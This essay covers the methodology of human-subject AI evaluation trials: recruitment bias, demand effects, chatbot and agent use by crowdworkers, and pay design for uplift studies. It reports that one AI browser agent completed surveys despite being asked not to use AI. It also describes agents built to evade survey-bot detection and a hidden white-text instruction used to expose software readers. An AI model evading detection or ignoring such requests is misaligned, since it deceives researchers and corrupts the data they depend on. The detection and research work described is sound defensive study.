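Some researchers rely on volunteers instead. LabintheWild, a website for online experiments, doesn't pay participants but shows them how their results compare with other people's. This attracts people who are curious about themselves or the subject, and removes the financial incentive to rush. Unpaid studies work better for short, interesting tests than for forty comparisons of nearly identical chatbot answers, which most volunteers would abandon. A volunteer study advertised as a chance to try a new AI model would also attract people who already like AI, much as a low-paid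 trial without AI deters them.

Which sample is better depends on the purpose of the study. Volunteers may resemble people who seek out a chatbot. If the researcher wants to know what happens when people who would not have sought out a chatbot use one, crowdworkers can stand in for them.

Offering money does not guarantee a broad sample. METR paid about 70% of the respondents to its 2026 survey, an average of $200 each, yet only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. The response rate was far higher among METR's staff and their contacts, and the staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. METR suspects that its staff remembered its earlier finding that developers overestimate those gains. Including more METR employees would therefore have lowered the average reported gain, regardless of what they were paid.

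### Stand-ins for malicious actors

Researchers recruit students, professionals or other experts in place of real attackers. Paskov and colleagues point out that the estimated uplift depends on how well the incentives, the task and its presentation lead these participants to behave as an attacker would.

Pay can reproduce some of an attacker's persistence, but it cannot easily reproduce a wish to hurt people, a fear of arrest or a need to work in secret. These differences can bias the result in either direction. A student may give up sooner than a fanatic would, which makes the danger look smaller. But the student also works openly in an equipped laboratory, with legally bought materials supplied by someone else and staff who prevent accidents, which makes success more likely than it would be in a garage.

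Stand-ins also decide for themselves whether to take part, and the wording of an advertisement can affect who does. An advertisement that mentions dangerous pathogens may put off people with moral objections and attract those who enjoy a difficult technical problem. A neutral description such as "a laboratory skills study" would attract a broader group, but participants must still learn enough about the work to give informed consent.

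Whether to recruit students or professionals depends on which attackers the researchers have in mind. Biology students can stand in for people who have some training but no practical experience. Professional virologists are closer to a well-funded group that already has expertise. Virologists will probably succeed more often than students, with or without AI, but AI may help them less because they already know much of what it could tell them. A small uplift among professionals is therefore not evidence that novices would gain little.

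Uplift also depends on how skilled participants are at using AI, so researchers can measure this skill before the trial and randomise more and less skilled participants separately, giving both arms a similar mix.

According to Paskov and colleagues, researchers sometimes choose a smaller, more carefully selected group because its results vary less and fewer people drop out. In a laboratory trial, this could mean recruiting only students who have already completed a demanding practical course. These students would probably stay to the end, but the trial would exclude people who give up early, who may be a large share of real novices.

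### Checks on recruitment and dropout

Selection is easiest to judge when researchers record, from the first invitation, how many people they approached, what rate they offered, how many refused and why. Refusals such as "Too busy" and "I won't work without AI" have very different implications for an AI trial. A one-minute questionnaire asking people who decline how often they use AI and how much they think it helps would show whether they differ from those who accept.

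If participants supply their own tasks, researchers can ask them to list everything they expect to do that week before they choose which tasks to submit. Comparing the two lists would show what share of tasks they withheld, which METR's survey of developers could not. Participants can also forecast how long each withheld task would take with and without AI, although the early trial shows how wrong such forecasts can be. It would be better to offer participants a large bonus to include a few randomly chosen withheld tasks in the trial.

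After randomisation, researchers should compare how many people or tasks each group has lost. METR's early trial ended with 136 completed tasks where AI was allowed and 110 where it was not. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time, and METR had assigned 25 of the tasks by a different method, so the imbalance alone is not alarming. Becker and colleagues also looked separately at the developers who had not accidentally lost any tasks, and found a similar slowdown. When someone abandons a task, the time already spent on it is a minimum for how long it would have taken, so leaving the task out discards information.

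If people are still missing, the report should give bounds on the uplift. Suppose a study assigns 100 people to each group. In the AI group, 90 people finish and 27 of them succeed, while in the control group 80 finish and 16 succeed. Among those who finished, the success rates are 30% and 20%, an uplift of 10 percentage points. If everyone who left the AI group would have failed and everyone who left the control group would have succeeded, the rates would be 27% and 36%, and AI would have lowered the success rate by 9 points. With the opposite assumptions, the rates would be 37% and 16%, an uplift of 21 points. These extremes are unlikely, and the recorded reasons for leaving may justify a narrower range. The bounds cover only people who joined the study. For those who refused, researchers need a table of assumptions like the one for withheld tasks.

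## Testing whether participants behave as they think researchers want

Paid participants may still try to give researchers the result they seem to want, which is called a demand effect. *Sixty years after Orne’s American Psychologist article* divides this effect into being aware of the hypothesis, being motivated to comply with it and having a strategy for doing so.

People who do what they think researchers want are sometimes sincere. A woman who thinks a chatbot is supposed to persuade her may look for merit in its arguments and come to agree with some of them. Asking participants to answer honestly would therefore not necessarily remove demand effects. Demand effects can also change how hard people work. In an uplift study, a participant may stay late because the staff seem to hope the AI will help.

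Pay mainly affects how motivated participants are to do what they think researchers want. A well-paid participant may feel grateful. A crowdworker may fear that the researchers will reject her work if her answers disappoint them, or hope that they will invite her to their next study. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) recruited only Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with an approval rating above 95% and more than 500 completed tasks. These requirements were fairly standard, so a worker whose rating fell too low would lose access to other researchers' studies too. Performance pay can have the opposite effect, because a participant who earns money for correct answers may have to give some up to please the researcher.

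Trying to please does not always distort the comparison between two groups. As de Quidt and colleagues show, an experiment measures

measured effect = true effect + demand effect in the AI group − demand effect in the control group.

If the treatment and control groups both raise their answers by 5 points, the demand effects cancel. Randomisation can't guarantee this, because the treatment may reveal the purpose of the study. People who hear a chatbot argue for a tax can easily guess what the researchers are testing, while a control group that chats with it about gardening may have no idea.

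### Putting limits on the demand effect

Researchers cannot observe what participants would have answered if they had no wish to please. The method that de Quidt and colleagues propose is to create demand effects deliberately, in both directions, and see how far the answers move. A persuasion trial could use it as follows:

1. Randomly assign participants to the chatbot or a control group.
2. Tell a random half of each group that the researchers expect people who read these instructions to report more support for the policy than they normally would. Tell the other half to expect less.
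3. Calculate the average answer in each of the four resulting groups.
4. Compare groups that received opposite messages to find the smallest and largest plausible effects.

The wording in the second step is truthful because the researchers do expect higher answers from people who have just read that the researchers expect higher answers.

Let T be the average answer in the chatbot group and C the average in the control group, with "high" or "low" for the message. The limits are

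T(low) − C(high) ≤ true effect ≤ T(high) − C(low).

The table gives invented results for support, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. It includes results for people who received no message, though they aren't needed to calculate the limits.

| Message | Chatbot group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers expect high support | 57 | 51 |
| No message | 56 | 50 |
| Researchers expect low support | 54 | 49 |

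Without a message, the chatbot seems to raise support by 6 points. The lower limit is 54 − 51 = 3 points and the upper limit is 57 − 49 = 8, so a demand effect could explain some but not all of the change. If the chatbot group's average had fallen to 50 after the "low" message, the lower limit would have been −1, and the researchers could not have ruled out that the chatbot persuaded nobody.

A rating study without a control group needs only two groups. Suppose researchers want to know whether people prefer a model's more cautious answers. If raters choose them 55% of the time after a "low" message and 62% after a "high" one, the true preference lies between those figures, so raters prefer the cautious answers more than half the time.

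The method assumes that participants, on average, move towards what the researchers say they expect, and that these messages are at least as powerful as the other cues in the study. Nobody can test the second assumption directly, and it may not hold. For example, after ten minutes with a chatbot that praises a carbon tax, a participant may not believe that the researchers expect her support to fall. Her answer would then still be too high, and so would the lower limit.

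To allow for strong cues, de Quidt and colleagues also tried a more forceful message, which began "You will do us a favor if you". They compared the effects of both versions with the results of five earlier studies of the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with another. Making the choice more or less anonymous, or changing whether a white foreigner was present, had reduced giving in those studies by about 21% on average. People who read the weak "low" message gave 17% less than those who read the "high" one, and the strong messages produced a gap of 42%. But giving fell by 61% in one of the earlier studies, more than even the strong messages could account for. Anonymity may affect generosity for other reasons, so the comparison is only suggestive.

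The choice of message can greatly affect the limits. In another of their experiments, participants alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, and some earned 1 cent per 100 points. This bonus raised the average score by 541 points. The weak messages gave limits of 530 and 588 points, while the strong ones gave 177 and 949. Both sets of limits support the conclusion that the bonus increased effort, but only the weak messages gave limits close enough together to show roughly how large the increase was.

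The limits are estimates, so they need confidence intervals. In the online appendix to de Quidt and colleagues' paper, the 95% interval for the bonus's effect with the weak messages ran from 410 to 702 points. Chance differences between participants therefore added much more uncertainty than the demand effect did.

Researchers who cannot afford extra groups can repeat a few questions at the end of the study, this time with a message. When de Quidt and colleagues did this with two of their tasks, they got limits similar to those from separate groups. Repeating the questions also shows which participants comply. About 65% changed their answers in the direction of the strong message, 30% did not change them and 5% changed them in the opposite direction.

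### How much people comply

Across seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and eleven tasks, answers after the "high" and "low" messages differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations when the messages were weak and about 0.6 when they were strong. In the dictator game, for example, people shared 32 or 38 cents of a dollar depending on which weak message they read, and 25 or 43 cents depending on which strong message they read.

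A persuasion trial is closer to the experiments in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018), which covered more than 12,000 people in five surveys. The researchers repeated five well-known designs from political science, on a white supremacist rally, partisan news, war against democracies, welfare and racial bias in hiring. Before each experiment, the researchers told a random group of participants the expected result. In one survey, they also told some participants that the opposite result was expected and gave a plausible reason for it.

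Without any hint, 33% of participants later picked the researchers' hypothesis from a list of six or seven, about twice the rate expected from random guessing. Stating the hypothesis outright in the first survey raised this share by 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in another, but it did not make the treatment effects significantly larger in any of the experiments. Many participants still could not identify the hypothesis minutes after reading it, which suggests that inattention protects some studies from demand effects.

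Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a $0.25 bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, this increased the effect by 14 percentage points in the war experiment and by 5 in the welfare experiment, although the second increase was only borderline significant. It made no detectable difference in samples from the survey company Qualtrics, whose participants seemed to pay less attention. Some crowdworkers can therefore produce the result a researcher wants, but they may need an incentive to do so. Flat pay gives them one only if they believe that approval of their work depends on their answers. Researchers can make this belief less likely by promising at the start to approve all completed work, whatever opinions it contains.

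People who work out the hypothesis by themselves could still inflate a study's results. To check this, Mummolo and Peterson identified participants who had guessed the purpose of the first experiment without help, and looked at how they behaved in the next one. The treatment effect was 6 points larger among these people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it were real and came entirely from participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted, it would raise the average effect from about 18 points to 21. Those 3 extra points would hardly change the conclusion of most political-science experiments, but they could account for the whole effect in a persuasion trial that found a 3-point change.

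More recent experiments on Prolific also found that people could learn the hypothesis without acting on it. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,254 people who played a dictator game, judged a moral dilemma or took part in an intervention on attitudes towards a group. Telling randomly chosen participants the hypothesis changed what they thought the study was about, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. The attitude experiment is the most relevant to AI persuasion, which also tries to change people's views.

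*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers gave participants explicit cues about the hypothesis. On average, responses moved 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis, with a confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.31. But the effects varied so much that the predicted range for a new result runs from 0.46 standard deviations in the opposite direction to 0.89 towards the hypothesis. A researcher therefore cannot correct a trial by subtracting the average demand effect.

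### Whether demand can reverse a conclusion

Some decisions depend only on whether AI has an effect and in which direction. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could change such a conclusion. They gave strong messages to 236 students, 756 Mechanical Turk workers and 732 people on Prolific, then compared groups that had received opposite messages.

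In one test, students had $20 and could give some of it to a food bank. The food bank received an average of $17.54 per student when the researchers matched donations and $8.92 when they didn't. The researchers then tried to shrink this difference with messages that asked students with matching for low donations and students without matching for high ones. The food bank still received $6.20 more per student with matching. Opposing messages also failed to remove two well-known effects in how people value lotteries, in any of the three samples.

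The messages distorted the conclusions more when there was otherwise no effect. Earlier research suggested that people would delay about the same amount of money by a week whether the week began today or tomorrow. Opposite messages did not change this conclusion among the students, but they created statistically significant differences in both online samples. Those samples were larger, so even a small demand effect could be significant.

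This matters for AI safety because finding no effect is often the reassuring result. Even if a chatbot persuades no one, a large online trial could find a small effect because participants try to give researchers the result they want. A trial that finds a large effect is less likely to be wrong about the effect's direction. Real studies rarely contain cues as strong or as sharply opposed as those in the Pittsburgh experiment, so it shows what could happen in an extreme case.

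In their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that demand effects probably have limited impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. Each reviewer helped run the bounding experiments or the Pittsburgh study, so their conclusion is not independent of that evidence.

### Short online tasks and long trials in person

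Most of this evidence comes from brief online tasks with little at stake. A researcher writing on a World Bank blog points out that participants in the bounding experiments split $1 or chose between sums as small as 10 cents, never met the researchers and did not expect to deal with them again. But people in a development programme may receive life-changing amounts, meet the staff repeatedly and think their answers will affect whether they get more. He cites his own evaluation of a business-plan programme, in which firms that had received support told the government they employed more people than they did.

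A laboratory uplift trial is more like such a programme, because participants may see the same staff for weeks, depend on them for wages and hope for a reference or another job. One sentence about what the researchers expect may be a much weaker cue than weeks of contact, so the bounding method could give limits that are too narrow.

Meeting researchers in person does not always make participants comply either. In *The good-subject effect*, someone secretly working with the researchers told 100 participants the supposed hypothesis before a laboratory task. Participants tended to confirm it, but this depended partly on their attitude towards the experiment or experimenter. Good pay and friendly staff might therefore strengthen a demand effect, while a dispute over wages could weaken or reverse it.

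The bounding experiments offer mixed evidence on pay. In the key-pressing task, strong messages changed effort about 3.5 times as much when participants earned nothing for their score as when they earned 1 cent per 100 points. De Quidt and colleagues estimate that pleasing the researchers was worth about as much to participants as another 0.2 cents per 100 points. Performance pay may therefore make people less responsive to the researchers' wishes. In other tasks, however, people responded about equally to the messages whether their choices involved real or imaginary money. De Quidt and colleagues suggest that higher stakes might also increase people's wish to return a favour. None of these comparisons tested generous flat pay over several weeks.

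Their evidence on the fear of having work rejected is also indirect. Members of a representative online panel, who had less experience of experiments, responded to the messages about as much as Mechanical Turk workers did. The comparison gives no sign that Mechanical Turk's approval system made workers more obliging, although the panel members earned rewards too.

### Expectations about AI in uplift studies

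In a drug trial, the control group can take a pill that looks like the drug, but an uplift study has no equivalent because people who spend hours talking to an AI model know they are using one. Paskov and colleagues report that the results may therefore reflect participants' expectations of AI as well as what the model can do.

Expectations can affect measured performance as well as opinions. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) describes a typing study in which researchers led participants to believe they were testing a keyboard based on research. This belief improved their performance and their ratings of the experience. Participants given AI may likewise keep going through setbacks because they expect to succeed. Those in the control group may be disappointed and give up early, especially if they joined to try a new model.

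Suppose that, with equal motivation, 20% of participants would succeed without AI and 30% with it. If hope raises the AI group's success rate to 32% and disappointment lowers the control group's to 16%, the measured uplift will be 16 percentage points instead of 10.

Whether this is an error depends on the research question. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can treat expectations as a distortion or as part of how people use AI. An attacker with a chatbot may also be more hopeful, so the 2 points from hope may belong in an estimate of real-world risk. But an attacker without a chatbot hasn't been randomly denied one. The 4 points from disappointment exist only because of the experiment, and a fair estimate of the real-world uplift would be 12 points.

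Expectations can also make the uplift look too small. Some people in a control group work harder to show that they can manage without AI, and some in the AI group relax because they expect the model to do the work. Researchers can look for these reactions by asking participants to estimate their chance of success just before and just after learning their group, and by recording how long each person works. A fall in the control group's hours soon after assignment would suggest discouragement. In a long trial, researchers should repeat the question, since participants' opinions of AI help can change, as they did in the eight-week laboratory trial.

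Equal pay for both groups removes one source of resentment. Offering AI access after the trial to participants without it may reduce their disappointment, as long as they cannot put off the task until then. A trial that compares two AI models can also use the same interface for both and hide their names, so that nobody knows who has the newer one. Experienced users may still recognise a model by its style or mistakes.

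### Partial remedies

Blinded scoring prevents scorers from favouring one group. Before they see a laboratory plan or an essay, someone else should remove the participant's group label and any obvious traces of AI use, such as pasted chatbot replies. Blinding does not remove the effects of participants' own expectations. If hope made someone work three extra hours and the work improved, a blinded scorer will correctly give it a higher mark.

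Researchers can also measure what people do instead of what they say. A persuasion trial could let participants give part of their bonus to a campaign, so that anyone who pretends to agree with the chatbot loses money. This remedy has limits, because people in the dictator game gave away real money and still responded to the messages. A larger sum would make it more expensive to please the researcher. Researchers could also measure a real decision that participants do not connect with the study.

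Neutral framing makes the hypothesis harder to guess. An invitation to "discuss public issues with a computer program" reveals less than one to "test whether AI can change your mind". Winichakul and colleagues note that experimental economists commonly use abstract descriptions, show each participant only one version of the treatment and keep answers anonymous. Persuasion researchers often want to ask about opinions before and after a conversation, because this makes small changes easier to detect. They can make the repetition less obvious by asking the first questions several days earlier and mixing them with questions on unrelated subjects. Revealing the hypothesis had little effect on Mummolo and Peterson's results, so an elaborate cover story is probably unnecessary in an ordinary online survey.

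Finally, researchers can ask participants what they think the study was about, first in their own words and then from a list. If hardly anyone guesses correctly, it is unlikely that many participants were trying to confirm the hypothesis. A correct guess is harder to interpret, because participants may know the hypothesis without acting on it, as was apparently true of most people in the online experiments.

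Comparing effects between participants who correctly guessed the study's purpose and everyone else in the same trial is also misleading, because the effect could have caused the guess. Someone whose opinion has just changed may conclude that the study is about persuasion. Mummolo and Peterson avoided this problem by grouping participants in one experiment according to their guesses about the previous one. A persuasion trial with several topics could group participants by their guesses after the first conversation, then compare the effects of the second.

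## Checking that paid participants do the work themselves

Asking people what they thought a study was about helps only if they answer the question themselves. Participants who work unsupervised can have a chatbot write their answers, or hand the whole study to an AI agent that reads the pages, clicks and types.

### Why payment per task rewards outsourcing

Suppose a study pays $2 for a task that takes ten minutes. Someone who does it honestly earns $12 an hour, but someone who uses a chatbot to finish in three minutes earns $40 an hour. So a fixed fee per task rewards speed, even though it counts as flat pay. Doubling the fee would raise these rates to $24 and $80, which widens the gap. Higher pay could still help indirectly, if people came to value the work more and worried about losing it.

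For *Artificial Effort* (2026), Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues gave 23 AI models eight short tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers or decoding letters. Each model tried each task 20 times. At 25 cents per correct answer, a participant who submitted a model's answers would have kept an average of $2.66 to $3.92 out of a possible $5 for each set of 20, after paying for the model. This doesn't account for the participant's own time. The models got every addition right but only 27% of the problems that asked for the number of zeros in a table. A participant who picked the best model for each task would still have averaged 93% correct.

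In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that platforms built around speed and payment reduce people's own interest in the work, and that higher pay alone won't stop them taking shortcuts. They cite a classic experiment in which children who expected a reward for drawing later drew less in their free time, but that setting is very different from crowdwork with chatbots available. None of the studies of AI use described below randomly varied participants' pay, so they cannot show how much pay affects AI use.

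### How often people use AI in an ordinary survey

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). The survey included multiple-choice questions and questions that people had to answer in their own words. The five-minute version paid $1.25 and the ten-minute version paid $2.50, or $15 an hour in both cases. All participants had an approval rating above 98% on their platform.

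Xu and Malkin used a script to record participants' typing, copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who copied a passage from the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, and anyone who pasted at least once per open-ended question. They also flagged people who admitted using AI when asked at the end, after being promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. One participant pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT", which ChatGPT displays when a user selects part of its reply, then deleted them before submitting.

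| Platform and version | Participants | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, pasting blocked | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The five-minute survey had the same pay and entry requirements on both platforms, so the rate of pay can't explain the gap between 8% and 83.7%. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Some of those Mechanical Turk participants may have been working together or running several accounts.

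Neither the longer survey nor the request to avoid AI made a statistically significant difference. In a group of 50, 8% is only four people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Even zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of 7%.

Preventing participants from pasting text seems to have reduced AI use on Mechanical Turk, but 29% of them then gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. About 14% sent no typing data, perhaps because they had disabled the script. Xu and Malkin had to estimate AI use in this group by inspecting the answers and records, so the 27.5% is not strictly comparable with the other figures.

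The researchers also had no way of knowing who had really used AI. Their method misses people who retype a chatbot's answer, and it flags people who used a chatbot only to correct their grammar. Flagged participants took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with about 6 for the others, though this difference could be due to chance. They may have been doing something else at the same time, or have cared more about avoiding effort than saving time.

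Many researchers nevertheless treat fast work as a warning sign. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and 28 of the 44 mentioned unusually fast completion as a sign. Twenty-five excluded the suspect answers, while six kept them without special treatment. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in this survey. Researchers who worry about AI use were probably more likely to take part.

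Other studies of Prolific show how much estimates depend on what researchers count. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 participants in mid-2025 and found that about 9% had probably not composed their own answers, despite measures to deter them. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, report that 45% of participants in a pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some answers were obviously written by AI, but copying a phrase does not prove AI use.

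For their main study, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting, added automated bot tests and hid an instruction in white text that software could read but people could not see. The share of participants who tried to copy or paste fell from 45% to 4.7%. Another check found that 1.6% (16 people) included the word "hazelnut", which showed that software had read the hidden text. Fourteen of the 16 had passed the automated scoring meant to identify bots. A few other participants passed every check and still submitted identical nonsense. Because the safeguards all changed together, it is unclear which of them caused the drop in copying and pasting.

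Earlier estimates for crowdworkers were often higher. Xu and Malkin cite an estimate of 33% to 46% for Mechanical Turk workers summarising text, and Zulkey (2024) reported that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools such as ChatGPT to answer questions.

### Automated respondents

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes surveys on its own. It gives each invented respondent an age, education, income and home state, keeps a record of earlier answers, and types with realistic mistakes. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions meant to catch careless participants. On a question where humans were supposed to type 17 and AI models the first five digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time.

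Passing one survey is easier than repeatedly getting paid for surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that platforms such as Prolific verify identities and track accounts across many studies, and that Westwood did not test his program against these checks. One of these critics works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

Prolific also funded *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere, and the flagged answers looked more like the work of older, simpler bots than of AI agents. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot verify these findings because Prolific has not given them access to its detector, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating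 online survey data?*

University researchers have since run a more open study, reported in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026). Zhang, Walatka and colleagues first tried their detection methods on 211 people who took the survey in person. Together, five tests wrongly flagged 2.4% of these people and caught every commercial agent that worked without human help. The same tests flagged 6% of participants on Prolific, 41% of those recruited through Mechanical Turk, and between 9% and 20% on five other platforms. An agent designed with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

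Even a low rate of false alarms matters when few participants are agents. If 40 of 1,000 participants are agents and the tests detect them all, the tests will also flag about 23 of the 960 humans, so more than a third of those flagged will be human. Researchers should therefore be slow to withhold pay. Researchers can also misread weak signals. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suspected bots among 39 Prolific participants because of their reaction times. They later accepted in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that this evidence was insufficient.

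The tests that Zhang and colleagues used look for agents and may miss a person who asks a chatbot to help with one or two answers. A platform can therefore have almost no agents and still have many participants who don't do all the work themselves.

### How secret AI use dilutes uplift

If people in the control group of an uplift study secretly use AI, the model will look less helpful than it is. Let U be the true uplift in percentage points and c the share of the control group that uses AI. If AI helps these people as much as everyone else,

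reported uplift = U × (1 − c).

Suppose 20% of people succeed without AI and 40% with it, so the true uplift is 20 points. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI, the group's success rate rises to 25% and the measured uplift falls to 15 points. The ratio between the two groups' success rates falls from 2 to 1.6.

Participants who break the rules may benefit from AI more or less than average. If their average benefit is B, the reported uplift is U − cB. If B is 40 points instead of 20, the reported uplift in the example falls to 10 points. A high B is plausible because the people who gain most from AI have the most reason to break the rule. METR's developers similarly avoided tasks they expected AI to speed up. Control participants may also use a stronger model than the one under test, which could make the tested model look useless.

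Some people in the AI group may never use the model, and some in the control group may use it anyway. If everyone would benefit equally from using it, the reported uplift is U × (a − c), where U is the true uplift and a and c are the shares of the AI and control groups who use the model. With a at 90% and c at 25%, a true uplift of 20 points is reported as 13.

Researchers should compare all participants as originally assigned, rather than remove the control participants they catch cheating. Removing them makes the two groups no longer alike, because the AI group still includes people who would have cheated. If everyone in the AI group used the model, researchers can then correct the result by dividing it by 1 − c. In the first example, 15 / 0.75 recovers the true 20 points. But if a detector catches only half of the cheating, c will appear to be 12.5% and the corrected uplift will be about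 17 points.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* found a similar dilution in simulations. An undetected cheating rate of about 9% could shrink measured effects by 10% and increase the number of participants needed by up to 30%. Participants flagged for cheating also scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rest, so undetected cheating in a control group could raise its scores substantially.

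### When a model responds to a model

In a persuasion trial, some apparent changes of opinion may be one model's response to another's arguments. This can make the measured effect too small or too large. Suppose support for a policy rises by an average of 4 points among the human participants, but a tenth of the sample are AI agents. The measured rise will be 3.6 points if the agents' answers never change, and 5.6 if their support rises by 20 points.

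AI agents can also produce a demand effect without any human participant. When Westwood ran his program through Mummolo and Peterson's experiment on war against democracies, it identified the study's purpose in 85% of runs in one condition and 96% in the other. In real survey data, Zhang and colleagues found that flagged answers shifted the average opinion on how ethical it was to complete surveys with AI. The average rating from Mechanical Turk was 2.33 with those answers and 1.22 without them. The lower rating was not significantly different from the 0.85 among people who took the survey in person.

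Ratings that participants copy from a chatbot can do more damage than random ones, because the chatbot may favour the same kind of answer every time. Suppose 55% of people prefer model A's answers to model B's, but a certain chatbot always picks B's. If a fifth of raters submit the chatbot's choices, A will win only 44% of comparisons and the ranking will reverse. High agreement among raters doesn't rule this out, because raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree. A developer that uses these ratings for RLHF will be training its model partly on the chatbot's preferences.

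Participants' use of chatbots is usually a less serious problem in red-teaming. An attack written with a chatbot's help still exposes a weakness, and a real attacker could get the same help.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Cost | New distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised sessions | High, because staff must watch | Loses people who cannot attend or dislike being watched, and may strengthen demand effects |
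| Logging typing and pasting | Low once the script works | Deters people who value privacy and flags those who draft answers elsewhere |
| Blocking pasting | Very low | May replace AI answers with useless ones |
| Amnesty question | Almost nothing | Undercounts AI use, and may suggest that it is acceptable |
| Higher flat pay | Rises with the sample | Changes who joins, and hourly pay rewards slow work |
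| Identity checks | Low if the platform does them | Excludes people who lack documents or want anonymity |

Supervising participants is the strongest check, and it adds little cost to a laboratory trial where staff are already present. It may be unaffordable for a persuasion trial with thousands of participants, but researchers could supervise a random subsample by video and compare its results with those of the other participants.

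Logging is more practical for large online studies, and Xu and Malkin recommend it over blocking. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises recording only how people enter text, such as whether they type or paste, and never sensitive information.

Researchers can include an amnesty question, which asks participants whether they used AI, and promise that admitting it will not affect their pay. Nobody on Prolific admitted it in Xu and Malkin's study, though their other checks flagged four people in the basic version. By contrast, in separate tests in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude browser agent correctly named itself in 33 of the 35 surveys it completed. It also refused all 30 attempts at the version that asked participants not to use AI, while Google's Gemini agent refused every version. Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 attempts despite the request. Asking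 participants not to use AI is therefore worthwhile even if it has little effect on humans, though Rilla and colleagues warn that it can make them more suspicious or self-conscious.

Hourly pay removes the reward for finishing early if researchers pay for the time participants actually spend. Participants can still have a chatbot do the work during paid time, so hourly pay works best with supervision or logging.

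Identity checks make it harder for one person to run many accounts, but a verified person can still use a chatbot. Criminals can also get around weak checks. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker identification numbers on Facebook.

Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, suggest running a broad baseline study first and inviting only people who did good work to the main study. This should remove many cheats, but it also removes honest people who are careless or easily bored. That may be acceptable in a control group standing in for determined attackers, but it would bias a rating study meant to show whether ordinary users notice a chatbot's mistakes.

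## Setting pay in trials of AI help with dangerous tasks

Pay for a control group that works without AI for weeks should give participants a reason to keep trying without giving them a strong reason to cheat. Performance pay encourages both effort and cheating. An hourly wage gives participants little reason to cheat, but they earn the same whether or not they try hard.

### What each kind of pay rewards

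Researchers can roughly estimate both incentives before a trial. For any participant,

expected reward for effort = bonus × extra chance of success from working harder,

and for someone in the control group,

expected reward for cheating = bonus × extra chance of success from using AI.

Suppose researchers pay $1,000 for completing a task, and 60% of half-hearted participants and 75% of hard-working ones complete it. Working hard then earns a participant an extra $150 on average. If secretly using AI would raise a control participant's chance of completing the task by 20 percentage points, cheating would earn an extra $200 on average. A participant who would lose $2,000 in future wages if staff noticed should expect to lose money by cheating if the chance of detection is above 10%.

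A bonus has much less effect when the task is very difficult. If working hard raises the chance of success from 4% to 8%, the extra effort adds only $40 to the expected payment from a $1,000 bonus. Paying for intermediate steps gives more participants a realistic chance of earning something.

The more a model helps with the task, the more participants in the control group stand to gain by cheating and using it. Contamination may therefore be worst when the model is most helpful, so a trial with generous success bonuses could underestimate uplift most for the most dangerous models.

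| Pay | Effort it encourages | Temptation for the control group to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | Time at work, but not necessarily good work | Low under supervision |
| Attendance bonus | Staying until the end | Low, because AI does not help anyone turn up |
| Milestone bonuses | Steady progress on the steps that earn money | Moderate, and it returns at each step |
| Bonus for full success | Hard work by people who think they can finish | High if they think AI would get them there |
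| Prize for the best results | Hard work by the leaders, while others may give up | High, because a small advantage can decide the winner |

A single prize for both groups is a poor choice if AI helps, because the control group is less likely to win and so has less reason to try. Separate prizes would fix this, but a control participant who cheated by using AI would then compete only with people who had none. The two main biology studies below did not randomly vary participants' pay, so the table is based on reasoning about incentives.

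### The Active Site trial

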